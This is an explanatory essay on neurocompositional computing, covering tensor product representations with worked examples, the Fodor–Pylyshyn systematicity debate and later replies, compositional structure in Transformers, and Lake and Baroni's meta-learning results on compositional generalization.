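# Neurocompositional computing: the proposal to combine compositional structure with continuous vectors in deep learning

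## Symbols, vectors and a way to encode one in the other

Neurocompositional computing is a research program in artificial intelligence and cognitive science about how neural networks should encode information. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neurocompositional computing* that human-level intelligence depends on two principles together. The Compositionality Principle is that encodings of complex information are built from smaller encodings, and that a system processes the whole by combining its results for the parts. The Continuity Principle is that encoding and processing use real numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Symbolic programs follow the first principle, and neural networks, which learn through small adjustments to numbers, follow the second. The founders of the research program think the most successful networks of this century owe part of their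 power to combining the two in a limited way, and they want to build networks that combine them more fully. Some other researchers expect ordinary networks to learn whatever structure they need, while others would rather put the structure in a separate symbolic component.

### Two ways to encode a word

The word "unlockable" can mean either "unable to be locked" or "able to be unlocked". The symbol structure [un [lock able]] represents the first meaning, and [[un lock] able] represents the second. Both structures contain the same symbols in the same order but group them differently. A program that has the structure can work out the meaning from the innermost brackets outward, without a separate dictionary entry for either sense.

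Symbols are discrete, so a position in a structure either holds "lock" or doesn't. The symbol "lock" is also no closer to "fasten" than to "giraffe" unless someone writes a rule relating "lock" to "fasten".

A neural network works with vectors, or lists of numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit (an artificial neuron). A vector of 300 numbers can be treated as a point in a 300-dimensional space. The weights on the connections between units determine how each layer's vector is transformed into the next layer's. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. "Lock" and "fasten" appear in similar contexts, so training on text gives them vectors that are close together. Nearby inputs produce similar outputs, so much of what the network has learned about "lock" carries over to "fasten" without separate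 training.

The other kind of carrying-over is compositional generalization, which means behaving correctly on new combinations of familiar parts. *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a review by Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), illustrates it with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Its ten names and ten predicates make 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorized the 100 sentences as unrelated items. The two would be indistinguishable on those sentences. But if both then learn the sentence Fz, which contains a new name, z, only the first will also understand Gz and Hz.

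Symbolic programs pass tests of this sort easily, combining "lock" and "-able" into "lockable", but they cannot easily get from "lock" to "fasten". Smolensky and colleagues describe twentieth-century neural networks as good at getting to "fasten" and poor at forming "lockable". A large enough network can approximate any function from vectors to vectors as closely as one likes, including one that treats "lockable" correctly. But very many functions fit the same training examples, and training did not particularly favor the one that handles new combinations.

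### The 1988 challenge

In the 1980s, modelling the mind with neural networks was called connectionism. Its best-known critique is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with memorizing a phrase book, where a traveller can learn any line without learning the rest.

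Their explanation was that the two thoughts have the same parts. The mind has one representation each of John, the girl and loving, and arranges them differently in the two thoughts. Each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms support this account, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kick the bucket", and the idiom is not systematic either. Earlier arguments for structured thought had relied on the claim that people could in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could reject. The argument from systematicity relies only on the sentences that people do in fact understand.

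A network without such parts offers no alternative to this explanation. Suppose it has one unit each for John-as-agent, loves and the-girl-as-patient. Turning on all three encodes the fact that John loves the girl. But because each unit is separate, John-as-agent is no more closely related to John-as-patient than to has-a-handle (Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison). So we still can't explain why anyone who can represent that John loves the girl can also represent that the girl loves John.

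A designer could wire up a network that does have the parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the network would then be the hardware for a symbol system. They pointed to the VAX, a computer of the period. At one level of description it is a network of threshold switches, and at another it is a conventional symbol-processing machine, but nobody learns how its programs work by studying the switches.

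Later writers usually present this as a dilemma. If a network lacks compositional structure, it fails to explain systematic thought, but if it has that structure, it merely implements a symbol system. Russin and colleagues call this framing a useful interpretation but concede that one could read the two horns as a single objection.

Two of the replies they report weaken the first horn. David Chalmers observed in 1993 that the argument appeals only to basic features that all networks share, including networks that implement symbol systems. If it worked, it would show that even those networks can't be systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not believe. Robert Hadley added in 1997 that symbolic machines don't guarantee systematicity either, since one can program them to have exactly the gaps that people lack. Both points are logically sound, but neither shows how a network's representations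 could have parts.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, tried to supply a way to encode symbolic structures in vectors, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted to do more than implement a symbol system in a network. Such a network might be faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, he wrote, but it would be just as brittle as the symbol system. His attempt addressed a puzzle now called the Central Paradox of Cognition, which is how the brain can be both a continuous and a discrete computer. The brain computes with neurons, and so with continuous quantities, yet since antiquity scholars have described language and reasoning with great precision in terms of discrete structures.

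Fodor and Pylyshyn see no paradox, because the two descriptions apply at different levels, as they do for the VAX. They also denied that graded behaviour is unique to networks, arguing that strict rules can produce it by interacting with one another or with an imperfect physical medium. Smolensky instead draws his picture from particle physics, where a discrete set of particle species exists within continuous state spaces. In his view, symbolic descriptions of language are informative and should be taken seriously, but they only approximate the underlying continuous process. This is the main disagreement, and it is partly empirical. The two sides debated it at MIT in 1988, and their written exchange ran to eight papers between 1987 and 2006, according to Smolensky's slides, *The Challenge of Compositionality for AI*.

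### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a symbol structure as a vector. It first separates the structure's elements, called fillers, from their positions, called roles. In the pair [lock able], the fillers are lock and able, and the roles are left (L) and right (R). Joining a filler to its role is called binding. The pair can then be represented as an unordered set of two bindings, lock:L and able:R, because the roles specify each element's position.

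Each filler gets a vector, which was already common practice for words. Each role gets a vector too, and this is the step that Smolensky's slides mark as new. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r and lays out the products in a grid, so that the entry in row i and column j is f<sub>i</sub> times r<sub>j</sub>. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. To encode the whole structure, one adds up the grids:

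$$S = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

(In this formula f<sub>i</sub> stands for the whole vector of the i-th filler.)

Vectors of two numbers are enough to see it work. Let lock = (1, 2), able = (3, 1), L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1). The pair [lock able] then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the first grid is lock ⊗ L and the second is able ⊗ R.

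Both words can be recovered from the sum. Multiplying the sum by the vector (1/2, 1/2) gives 4/2 − 2/2 = 1 in the top row and 3/2 + 1/2 = 2 in the bottom row, which is (1, 2), the vector for lock. Multiplying it by (1/2, −1/2) gives (3, 1), the vector for able. Recovering a filler from its role in this way is called unbinding.

The unbinding vector for L is (1/2, 1/2) because it has to give 1 when multiplied by L and 0 when multiplied by R. The two products are 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Unbinding with this vector therefore returns whatever is in the left-hand position unchanged, with nothing left over from the right-hand position.

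Now reverse the pair. For [able lock] the recipe gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is a different grid. Had one simply added the word vectors, both orders would have come out as (4, 3), with no way to tell them apart. In this example (4, 3) is still there as the first column of both grids, because both role vectors happen to begin with 1. The second column holds the difference between the two words, and its sign flips with the order.

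In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) make the same point with digits. A plain sum of digit vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. One could give every combination of digit and position its own vector, but the number of vectors grows quickly, and the scheme leaves out how the combinations are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this second objection about John-as-agent nearly forty years earlier. A TPR makes the relation explicit. The vector (1, 2) is used in both lock:L and lock:R, so "lock" remains the same item in "lockable" and "unlock".

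The encoding is also continuous. Suppose training has given "fasten" the vector (1.1, 1.9), close to that of "lock". Then [fasten able] has the rows (4.1, −1.9) and (2.9, 0.9), and each entry is within 0.1 of the corresponding entry for [lock able]. A network that responds similarly to nearby grids will therefore respond similarly to these two pairs.

A TPR therefore gives a network the parts it supposedly lacks under the first horn of the dilemma. The second horn is harder to judge from the encoding alone. If an engineer stored structures as TPRs and then applied ordinary symbolic rules to them one at a time, Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly call the result an implementation of a symbolic system. Smolensky instead had in mind networks that operate on the whole pattern at once and satisfy many soft constraints in parallel. Whether that is a different theory of the mind depends on whether such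 processing does anything useful that the rules do not.

The recipe also does not specify which roles to use. For a string of letters, the obvious roles are positions such as first, second and third, but a role can also be "comes between w and d". Smolensky points out that the English past tense depends on neighbouring sounds rather than their positions in the word, so roles based on neighbours suit it better. The choice of roles also affects which strings a network confuses in memory. If the roles are positions and the network stores ab and cd together by adding their encodings, the sum is the same as for ad and cb. Roles based on the right-hand neighbour avoid this confusion but cause others.

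### Exact recovery and its cost

Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, that is, when no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky proved this for structures in which each role has at most one filler. L and R are at right angles in the example, but role vectors don't have to be. If R were (1, 0) instead, the matrix for [lock able] would have the rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). The unbinding vector for L would then be (0, 1), and it would still return (1, 2).

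A cruder method multiplies by the role vector itself instead of calculating an unbinding vector. When the roles are at right angles, this works up to a constant. In the first example, multiplying by L gives (2, 4), which is twice lock. With the replacement R, multiplying by L gives (5, 5), which is twice lock plus able. Smolensky calls the unwanted part intrusion, and it grows as the two roles become more similar.

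Vectors of two numbers allow at most two linearly independent roles. With L and R as before, a third role with the vector (1, 0) lies exactly halfway between them, so a filler in that role produces the same grid as the same filler at half strength in both L and R. This overlap prevents a clean three-place sequence, but it is also useful to the neurocompositional program because it gives a meaning to an element that is partly in one position and partly in another, which no discrete structure can express.

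Smolensky calculated how bad the failures become when a network assigns random vectors of length one to an unlimited number of positions and uses the cruder method. By his formula, the expected total intrusion equals the strength of the right answer at about 13 bindings when role vectors have 100 numbers, and at about 26 when they have 400, because this number of bindings grows with the square root of the dimension. He considered the estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of all errors, while in practice errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Recovery gets gradually noisier as the structure grows, whereas a system with a fixed number of slots would run out of them.

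Slots are a special case of the recipe. With L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), the grid for [lock able] is the two word vectors side by side. Many networks of the 1980s stored sequences this way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, received text through seven separate pools of units, one per letter. If every unit only computes weighted sums, slots and spread-out roles lead to equivalent behaviour, with minor qualifications. They differ when the network has nonlinear units or there are more positions than slots, and they also differ in what a network can learn and how it responds to damage.

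TPRs can be large because the number of entries is the filler dimension times the role dimension. Exact unbinding needs at least as many role dimensions as there are roles in use, so encoding twenty words in separate positions, with 300 numbers per word, takes at least 6,000 numbers. If the fillers are themselves structures, each level of nesting multiplies the size by the role dimension again.

For this reason, working models often compress the grid. Some early ones discarded units. Smolensky shows, for example, that Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the English past tense uses a tensor product with many of its units removed. The more general method applies a fixed linear transformation, which turns the grid into a shorter vector whose entries are weighted sums of the original ones. According to Smolensky and colleagues, many other schemes for putting structure into vectors are TPRs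 compressed in this way. Zhang and McCoy hypothesize that the internal vectors of trained networks also take this form, with a learned linear transformation applied to a TPR.

Compressing grids into fewer dimensions must map some different grids to the same vector, so whether it works depends on which structures the network needs to distinguish. In the small example, keeping only the first column gives (4, 3) for both orders, so it loses the word order that the roles were meant to record. Keeping only the second column distinguishes [lock able] from [able lock], but it confuses any two pairs of words whose vectors differ by the same amount. With a few thousand words in several hundred dimensions, such collisions may be rare, and a network can learn a transformation that avoids the collisions that matter for its task.

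## The case for satisfying both principles at once

A TPR shows that a single encoding can have parts and still vary continuously. It doesn't show that an intelligent system needs such encodings. For that, Smolensky and colleagues argue from the human mind and from the record of twentieth-century AI. They don't number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cognition is compositional. People understand new situations by combining what they understand about familiar parts.
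2. Human cognition is continuous. The brain computes with quantities that vary by degrees, and people generalize by similarity.
3. AI systems that followed only one of the two principles fell short, and each kind fell short where the missing principle would have helped.
4. In central areas of cognition a single encoding obeys both principles, so a designer cannot give each principle a component of its own.
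5. Therefore human-level intelligence requires computing that satisfies both principles at once, in the same encodings.

### Is thought compositional and continuous?

The evidence that thought is compositional is the long success of theories that describe it that way. Smolensky and colleagues illustrate such theories with three functions. One turns the grammatical tree for "Kim hates symbols" into the tree for "Kim really hates symbols" by inserting the adverb in the middle. Another simplifies a ratio of ratios into a product of ratios. The third chains implications, so if rain means I will drive, and driving means I will need to charge my car, then rain means I will need to charge my car. Each function refers only to positions in a structure, so it works whatever words, numbers or statements fill them. Smolensky and colleagues think fast, unconscious processes are compositional too, such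 as seeing familiar objects in a new arrangement.

They claim that such theories approximate cognition well, which is weaker than claiming that the mind contains the structures the theories describe. An ellipse describes a planet's orbit very well, though nothing in the planet encodes an ellipse. Concluding that the mind does contain the structures requires the inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn drew from systematicity, that internal parts best explain the pattern.

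The founders' case for continuity begins with the fact that the brain is a neural computer. This is weak evidence by itself, because the voltages in a digital chip also vary continuously, and engineers design the chip so that small differences don't matter. Better evidence comes from behaviour that discrete structures describe badly, and the founders' main example is French pronunciation. The word *ami* (friend) starts with a vowel, but a speaker says "tami" in *petit ami*, "nami" in *un ami* and "zami" in *les amis*. A theory with discrete positions has to put the t either at the end of *petit* or at the start of *ami*. Smolensky, Rosen and Goldrick instead proposed in 2020 that it occupies both positions to some degree. In their account, the stored form of *ami* begins with a faint t, n and z, each at a strength of 0.09, and the end of the previous word determines which, if any, the speaker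 pronounces.

According to Smolensky and colleagues, no single theory that forces such sounds into discrete positions can explain the whole pattern, not even a probabilistic one. If they are right, this is good evidence, because the structure itself comes in degrees and not only the meanings of words. It also supports the claim that one encoding can obey both principles, since the t is both part of a structure and a matter of degree, and would be awkward to divide between a symbolic component and a neural one. But their evidence of this kind comes from linguistics, mostly from the sounds of words, and they offer no comparable analysis of planning or mathematical reasoning, where positions look much more discrete.

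### What the failures show

Symbolic systems were too rigid, and neural networks were poor at new combinations. The founders read these failures as evidence that each lacked what the other had. But the networks of the time were also small and had little training data, which could also explain their failures. Smolensky and colleagues accept that computing power and data explain much of the later progress. They add, in the longer tutorial *Neurocompositional computing in human and machine intelligence* (2022), that networks also changed qualitatively in how they used the computing power. History alone can't separate the two explanations, because structure and scale increased together.

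It is also unclear whether traditional networks failed to generalize to new structures because they lacked compositional encodings, as the founders say. McClelland and Plaut addressed a related claim in *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, which discusses how infants learn patterns of syllables. A network benefits from past training only if a new input activates some of the units whose weights that training changed. McClelland and Plaut argued that this overlap can arise in the network's internal units, whose responses are shaped by training, and that critics had misunderstood the requirement as one of overlap between the inputs themselves. Training might therefore lead "lock" on the left and "lock" on the right to activate some of the same internal units without a designer arranging it.

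The old failures show that training did not produce good compositional encodings in those networks, but they leave open whether it could. The founders' own paper describes an ordinary network that formed internal vectors very close to a tensor product representation (TPR) after broad training on simple robot commands. The premise therefore holds best as a claim about what networks tend to learn from limited data.

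### From human thought to reliable AI

If people do think with encodings that are both compositional and continuous, then such encodings, together with whatever else the brain has, are sufficient for human-level intelligence. They may not be necessary, since a machine might reach the same performance without them. The argument is therefore weakest where it moves from how people think to what AI requires.

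Part of the case Smolensky and colleagues make doesn't depend on psychology. They hold that "the world is strongly compositional". Scenes contain objects that contain smaller objects, and plans contain sub-plans. Any learner with limited experience has to guess about cases it hasn't met, and it will guess better if its encodings have the same parts as the world. This advantage grows quickly with the number of parts. If Evans's toy language had 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, a learner who knew the rule for combining them would need only 2,000 words to cover a million sentences.

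Compositional structure matters for reliability because an engineer may be able to test only a thousand of a million possible combinations. If the system processes the same parts in the same way everywhere, the engineer has some reason to expect the rest to work too. But this reason applies equally whether a network learned its parts from data or its designer built them in. It also applies to a purely symbolic system, within the range of material it can handle. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the founders' own: a system that has to handle many new combinations of graded material, with limited data, will probably do better if its encodings satisfy both principles. Whether the principles also have to be built in depends on what encodings ordinary training produces.

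### What convolutional networks and Transformers have

The founders also apply their two principles to the most successful networks of this century. A convolutional network, long the standard design for recognizing images, arranges the units of each layer in a grid that mirrors the image. Small feature detectors scan every patch, so a detector for vertical edges works wherever the edge is. Each later layer combines the results for neighbouring patches into results for larger ones, until they cover the whole image. The network thus analyses the whole by combining analyses of its parts, as the Compositionality Principle requires, and training tunes the detectors by small adjustments, as the Continuity Principle allows.

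The design of a convolutional network fixes which patches are grouped together, based on their location. A rule that groups neighbours by position alone can't produce both groupings of "unlockable", and the sub-plans of a plan have no location. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are clearly unable to capture abstract structure. This is too strong if it means that no such network could give the right answers, because a large network can approximate so many functions, even though the design doesn't help with the task.

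A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, computes its groupings afresh for every input. Each layer holds one vector for each word (strictly, for each word or piece of a word). To update the vector of word i, the layer first calculates a weight a<sub>ij</sub> for each word j, based on how well the vectors of the two words match. It then forms a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} V x_j$$

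Here x<sub>j</sub> is the current vector of word j, V is a matrix learned in training, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer adds o<sub>i</sub> to word i's vector, processes the result and passes it on. Engineers call this weighting attention. The weights define a graph with a point for each word and a link of strength a<sub>ij</sub> from word j to word i. In trained models, these links partly match the relations between words that linguists describe.

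Smolensky and colleagues see the graph as a real but limited form of compositional structure. They object that the rest of the network cannot access it. After a layer has used its graph, they write, "the graph disappears". They think the graph would count as an encoding only if some activation vector represented it.

No later layer receives the numbers a<sub>ij</sub>, but every later layer receives vectors that depend on them. The question is what is missing from those vectors.

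A weighted sum can lose information about which words contributed to it. Suppose the vectors Vx<sub>j</sub> for three words are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 give the same sum, (2, 2), as weights of 0, 0 and 1. Later layers therefore get the same vector whether the links came from the first two words or only from the third. This happens because three vectors in two dimensions cannot be linearly independent. If they were independent, every set of weights would give a different sum. Working models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, so exact collisions between a few strongly linked words are less of a concern, although a long text can have more words than the vectors have dimensions.

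The other possible loss is what kind of link it was. In "Jack loves Jill", suppose the layer adds half of Jack's vector and half of Jill's to the vector for "loves". If those vectors encode only the names, "Jill loves Jack" gives the same result, and nothing records who loves whom. Transformers have two ways around this. They include information about each word's position in the text, which can travel along with the word. They also run several attention calculations side by side in each layer, called heads, and each head h has its own weights and its own matrix V<sub>h</sub>. Suppose that training has made one head link verbs to their subjects and another link verbs to their objects. Then the two sentences contribute

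$$V_1\,\text{Jack} + V_2\,\text{Jill} \quad\text{and}\quad V_1\,\text{Jill} + V_2\,\text{Jack}$$

to the vector for "loves", and these are generally different.

If one puts the vectors for Jack and Jill side by side in two slots and applies a fixed linear transformation, one gets V<sub>1</sub>Jack + V<sub>2</sub>Jill. This sum is therefore a compressed TPR in which the heads serve as roles. So an ordinary Transformer can write a labelled link into a vector that later layers read, an ability the founders say it lacks.

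The founders of neurocompositional computing propose a modified Transformer called the NECSTransformer, after Neurally-Encoded Compositionally-Structured Tensor computing, their name for computing with tensor product representations. In this network each word generates several role vectors. For each role, the layer gathers a filler, which is a weighted sum over other words, and binds it to the role before passing the result on. The roles can change with the word, the layer and the input, whereas an ordinary attention head applies the same matrix to everything it gathers. If an ordinary head links a digit to a numerator in one arithmetic problem and to a denominator in the next, it marks both links the same way, while the NECSTransformer can mark them differently. In a NECSTransformer trained on mathematics, the encoding of a digit in a divisor included a role that the researchers could interpret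 as "denominator", bound to a filler from a digit in the numerator.

The role label adds little information in the strict sense. The network computes a word's role vectors from the word's own vector, which an ordinary Transformer also passes on, mixed with what the attention heads have gathered. A later layer could often recover the relation from that mixture. An explicit label makes this unnecessary and puts the relation in a form that the network can use in the same way every time.

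Transformers can carry relations forward, although "the graph disappears" suggests otherwise. They do so only if training happens to produce heads and later layers that preserve the relations, and the design does little to encourage this. The diagnosis is thus about inductive bias, which means whatever in a network's design or training makes it favour some solutions over others that fit the same data. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters. It is also hard to say how much of the Transformer's success comes from its graph, because the design also lets computers process all the words of a text in parallel during training, which made it much easier to use more data and computing power.

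### Three generations and what the third is supposed to add

Smolensky and colleagues sort networks into generations by how much compositional structure their designs provide. The first generation consists of convolutional networks, which have spatial structure, and Transformers, which have data-flow graphs. The second generation, which builds explicit TPRs, includes the NECSTransformer and several networks from 2018 to 2021 that answer questions, caption images, summarize text or write short programs. The third generation was still a plan in 2022. The numbering reflects the founders' preference, and the second generation did not replace the first in general use.

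The founders are frank that the gains from explicit TPRs were smaller than one would expect from full compositional ability. They give three reasons.

The most basic is that nothing in a second-generation network explicitly biases it toward using the separation of fillers from roles. A TPR contains the same vector for "lock" whether the word is on the left or the right, but the next layer needn't treat the two cases alike. Take the vectors from the earlier example, with lock = (1, 2), L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1). The two bindings are

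$$\text{lock} \otimes L = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{lock} \otimes R = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that a unit should output 3 whenever it receives "lock", and that training only ever presents the word on the left. The unit multiplies each of the four entries by a weight and adds up the results. It could put a weight of 1 on both entries in the first column and 0 on the others. This gives 1 + 2 = 3 on the left and also 3 on the right, as desired. Or it could have the weights

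$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3 & 0.3\\ 0.6 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

which give 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3 on the left but 0.3 − 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 on the right. Both solutions fit the training example perfectly. If the weights start at zero and training adjusts them by the usual small steps, the unit ends up with the second solution and fails completely on the right.

This happens because the roles L and R are at right angles. One can measure the similarity of two grids by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. For two bindings, the result is the similarity of the fillers, measured the same way, times the similarity of the roles. The similarity of L and R is zero, so a simple unit of this kind carries nothing over from one position to the other. Roles at right angles make unbinding easy, but here they also block generalization. A network could avoid this by unbinding the word first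 and then applying the same weights to it wherever it came from. Deeper networks may learn to do this, but a TPR alone doesn't make them do so. Smolensky and colleagues say that a bias toward this kind of processing, built into the network's structure, will be a key component of the third generation.

The founders' next reason is that second-generation networks cannot embed one structure in another. On paper this is easy, since a filler can itself be a structure. The encoding of [un [lock able]] has "un" on the left and the whole grid for [lock able] on the right:

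$$\text{un} \otimes L + (\text{lock} \otimes L + \text{able} \otimes R) \otimes R$$

With vectors of two numbers, the first term has four entries and the second has eight, so a network that uses such encodings needs a way to hold parts of different depths together. Smolensky (2012) had already shown that networks in this framework can compute a class of recursive symbolic functions. But getting a network to learn the weights for this is a separate problem from designing them, and the necessary operations were still in development in 2022.

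The last reason concerns grammar. In the early 1990s Smolensky, working with Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Alan Prince, developed harmonic grammars, in which a network's connections encode constraints of different strengths and the grammatical form is the pattern of activity that best satisfies them overall. French again gives a simple example, with invented strengths. Suppose one constraint, of strength 3, requires a syllable to begin with a consonant, and another, of strength 2, forbids pronouncing a weak final consonant. In *petit ami*, leaving out the t breaks the first constraint, for a penalty of 3, and pronouncing it breaks the second, for a penalty of 2, so the speaker pronounces it. In *petit copain*, the next word already begins with a consonant, so leaving out the t breaks neither constraint and the speaker drops it. Neither constraint is an absolute rule, and the outcome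 depends on how they trade off.

Related ideas had a large influence on linguistics, and the founders hope that processing by optimization will have a similar influence on AI. This is much more speculative than their other two proposals, because a theory that explains which forms a language allows need not be a good basis for software that summarizes articles. The missing bias directly affects whether a network generalizes at all, and philosophers had raised a version of this problem three decades earlier.

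### Permitting systematicity and guaranteeing it

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky's claim that distributed encodings escape the original dilemma. Their main objection grants that he can build a systematic network, wired so that it can represent aRb (say, that John loves the girl) exactly when it can represent bRa (that the girl loves John). But they argue that connectionist architecture equally permits a network that can represent aRb exactly when it can represent zSq, an unrelated relation between unrelated things. In a symbolic architecture, the connection between aRb and bRa is built in. An architecture that permits systematic minds as one option among many does not explain why they are the rule.

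Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky by questioning what "architecture" refers to. Connectionism in general guarantees almost nothing, because the word covers nearly any non-symbolic, massively parallel system. A TPR architecture is more specific, because it binds and adds in the same way whatever the fillers are. A system that has vectors for a, R, b and the roles can therefore represent bRa if it can represent aRb. Hadley made the compatible argument that the kind of necessity Fodor and McLaughlin demanded is present in some connectionist architectures just as much as in symbolic ones.

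Guarini gives a similar answer to their complaint that a vector has no unique decomposition. The complaint is mathematically correct. The grid for [lock able], with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), also encodes a different pair, with fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1), if the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). But one could also cut the written sentence "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbolic machine divides it correctly only because its design specifies where words end, and a TPR network's design can specify the roles in the same way.

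I think Guarini is right about representation, but his argument doesn't extend to what a trained network does with its representations. The unit that recognized "lock" only on the left had a perfectly systematic encoding available to it, with "lock" able to appear in either position. Smolensky and colleagues admit that nothing explicitly biases their second-generation networks toward exploiting the separation of fillers and roles. This concedes most of Fodor and McLaughlin's point as it applies to learned processing. These networks permit systematic behaviour and may make it more likely, but their design doesn't ensure it.

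The concession covers only the networks built so far, and a later design could apply the same processing to every filler regardless of role. The facts may also not require an absolute guarantee, since symbolic programs can have gaps too, as Hadley pointed out in 1997. If human systematicity is only a strong tendency, a strong bias could explain it.

But a stronger bias also brings the network closer to the other side of the dilemma, where it implements a symbolic theory. A network that applies one operation to whatever fills a position, with no exceptions, is doing what a symbolic rule does. Smolensky's answer, as Guarini reconstructs it, is that his systems have a split level. In a symbolic system, a description in terms of representations completely and precisely accounts for what happens next, as long as the hardware works properly. In Smolensky's networks, only a description in terms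 of individual units does that, and a description in terms of symbols is approximate. On Guarini's definition, a network implements a symbolic theory only if that theory is complete at its own level, so these networks don't implement one.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied that lower levels of description are often more precise, as molecules are below neurons and quarks below molecules, and that this doesn't make the higher level illegitimate. Guarini thinks they missed the point, because the imprecision in a split-level system would remain even if every neuron worked flawlessly. I agree with him, but it follows that whether a network merely implements a symbolic program depends on the network. If its states always stayed close to discrete structures and a symbolic program predicted its behaviour without error, it would in practice be an implementation. It would be something else if it used in-between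 states, such as a t that is half in each word, to do things the program couldn't.

Some critics would reject even that. In the grid for [lock able], no entry or group of entries is the vector for "lock". Guarini treats this as the decisive difference from symbolic systems, where the parts are always present in the whole. By contrast, Tetzlaff argues in *Bee-ing There* (2006) that this kind of constituency is why connectionism cannot explain systematic abilities, since the mechanisms in a network respond to the activity of individual units and not to parts of a representation. I find this less convincing than the complaint about guarantees. Replacing "lock" with "fasten" in the encoding changes the grid by a calculable amount, and so changes whatever a later layer unbinds from it. That seems to be as much causal influence as a part needs to explain behaviour.

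The two sides never reached agreement. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major defender of the symbolic view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Smolensky later published a sixty-seven-page reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, and McLaughlin answered only part of it in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997). According to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a blog post by the chair of a conference session on Smolensky and Legendre's 2006 book, Smolensky said that neither side had persuaded the other and that most connectionists had ignored his proposal. He thought they had ignored it because he had never shown, with a working model and real data, that it did better than an ordinary network.

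## The case that training and scale are enough

If an ordinary network can learn from its training how to combine familiar parts, a designer has little reason to build in roles and fillers. For years, the evidence suggested that ordinary networks could not learn this well. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. According to Russin and colleagues, the networks in the original study did almost perfectly when the researchers split the commands into training and test sets at random. But when the training set included many complex commands with other verbs and "jump" only as a one-word command, the networks got about 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right.

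Five years later, Lake and Baroni brought a standard Transformer close to perfect on this test, mainly by changing how they trained it.

### Practice at combining words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) call their method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning gives a network a long series of small learning problems, called episodes, rather than fitting it to one body of data as ordinary training does. The aim is for the network to get better at solving new problems.

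Each episode is a tiny made-up language. In the one that Lake and Baroni reserved for testing, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The other words are functions. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. The instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue green red green.

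Training goes as follows:

1. A program makes up a language at random, with four words for colours and three functions, and writes 14 study examples that pair instructions with their outputs.
2. The network receives all the study examples together with a new instruction in the same language.
3. The network produces an output, and training adjusts its weights to make the desired output more likely.
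4. The next episode uses a different language.

Lake and Baroni trained a Transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, on 100,000 episodes. The model had no symbolic machinery or hand-designed encodings. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to infer the new language from the study examples in its input.

Changing the language between episodes removes the kind of shortcut that let a unit fit its training examples while recognizing "lock" only on the left. With eight words and six colours to draw from, "dax" means red in about one episode in twelve. Storing a fixed meaning for "dax" in the weights is therefore nearly useless, so training favours weights that look up each word in the study examples and combine the results.

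Lake and Baroni also tested 25 people on the language, giving them 14 examples to study and then ten new instructions to answer. They were exactly right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. When the most systematic trained network's answers were sampled from its output probabilities, it scored 82.4% and 77.8% on the same measures. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one colour, even when the word was a function. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no errors.

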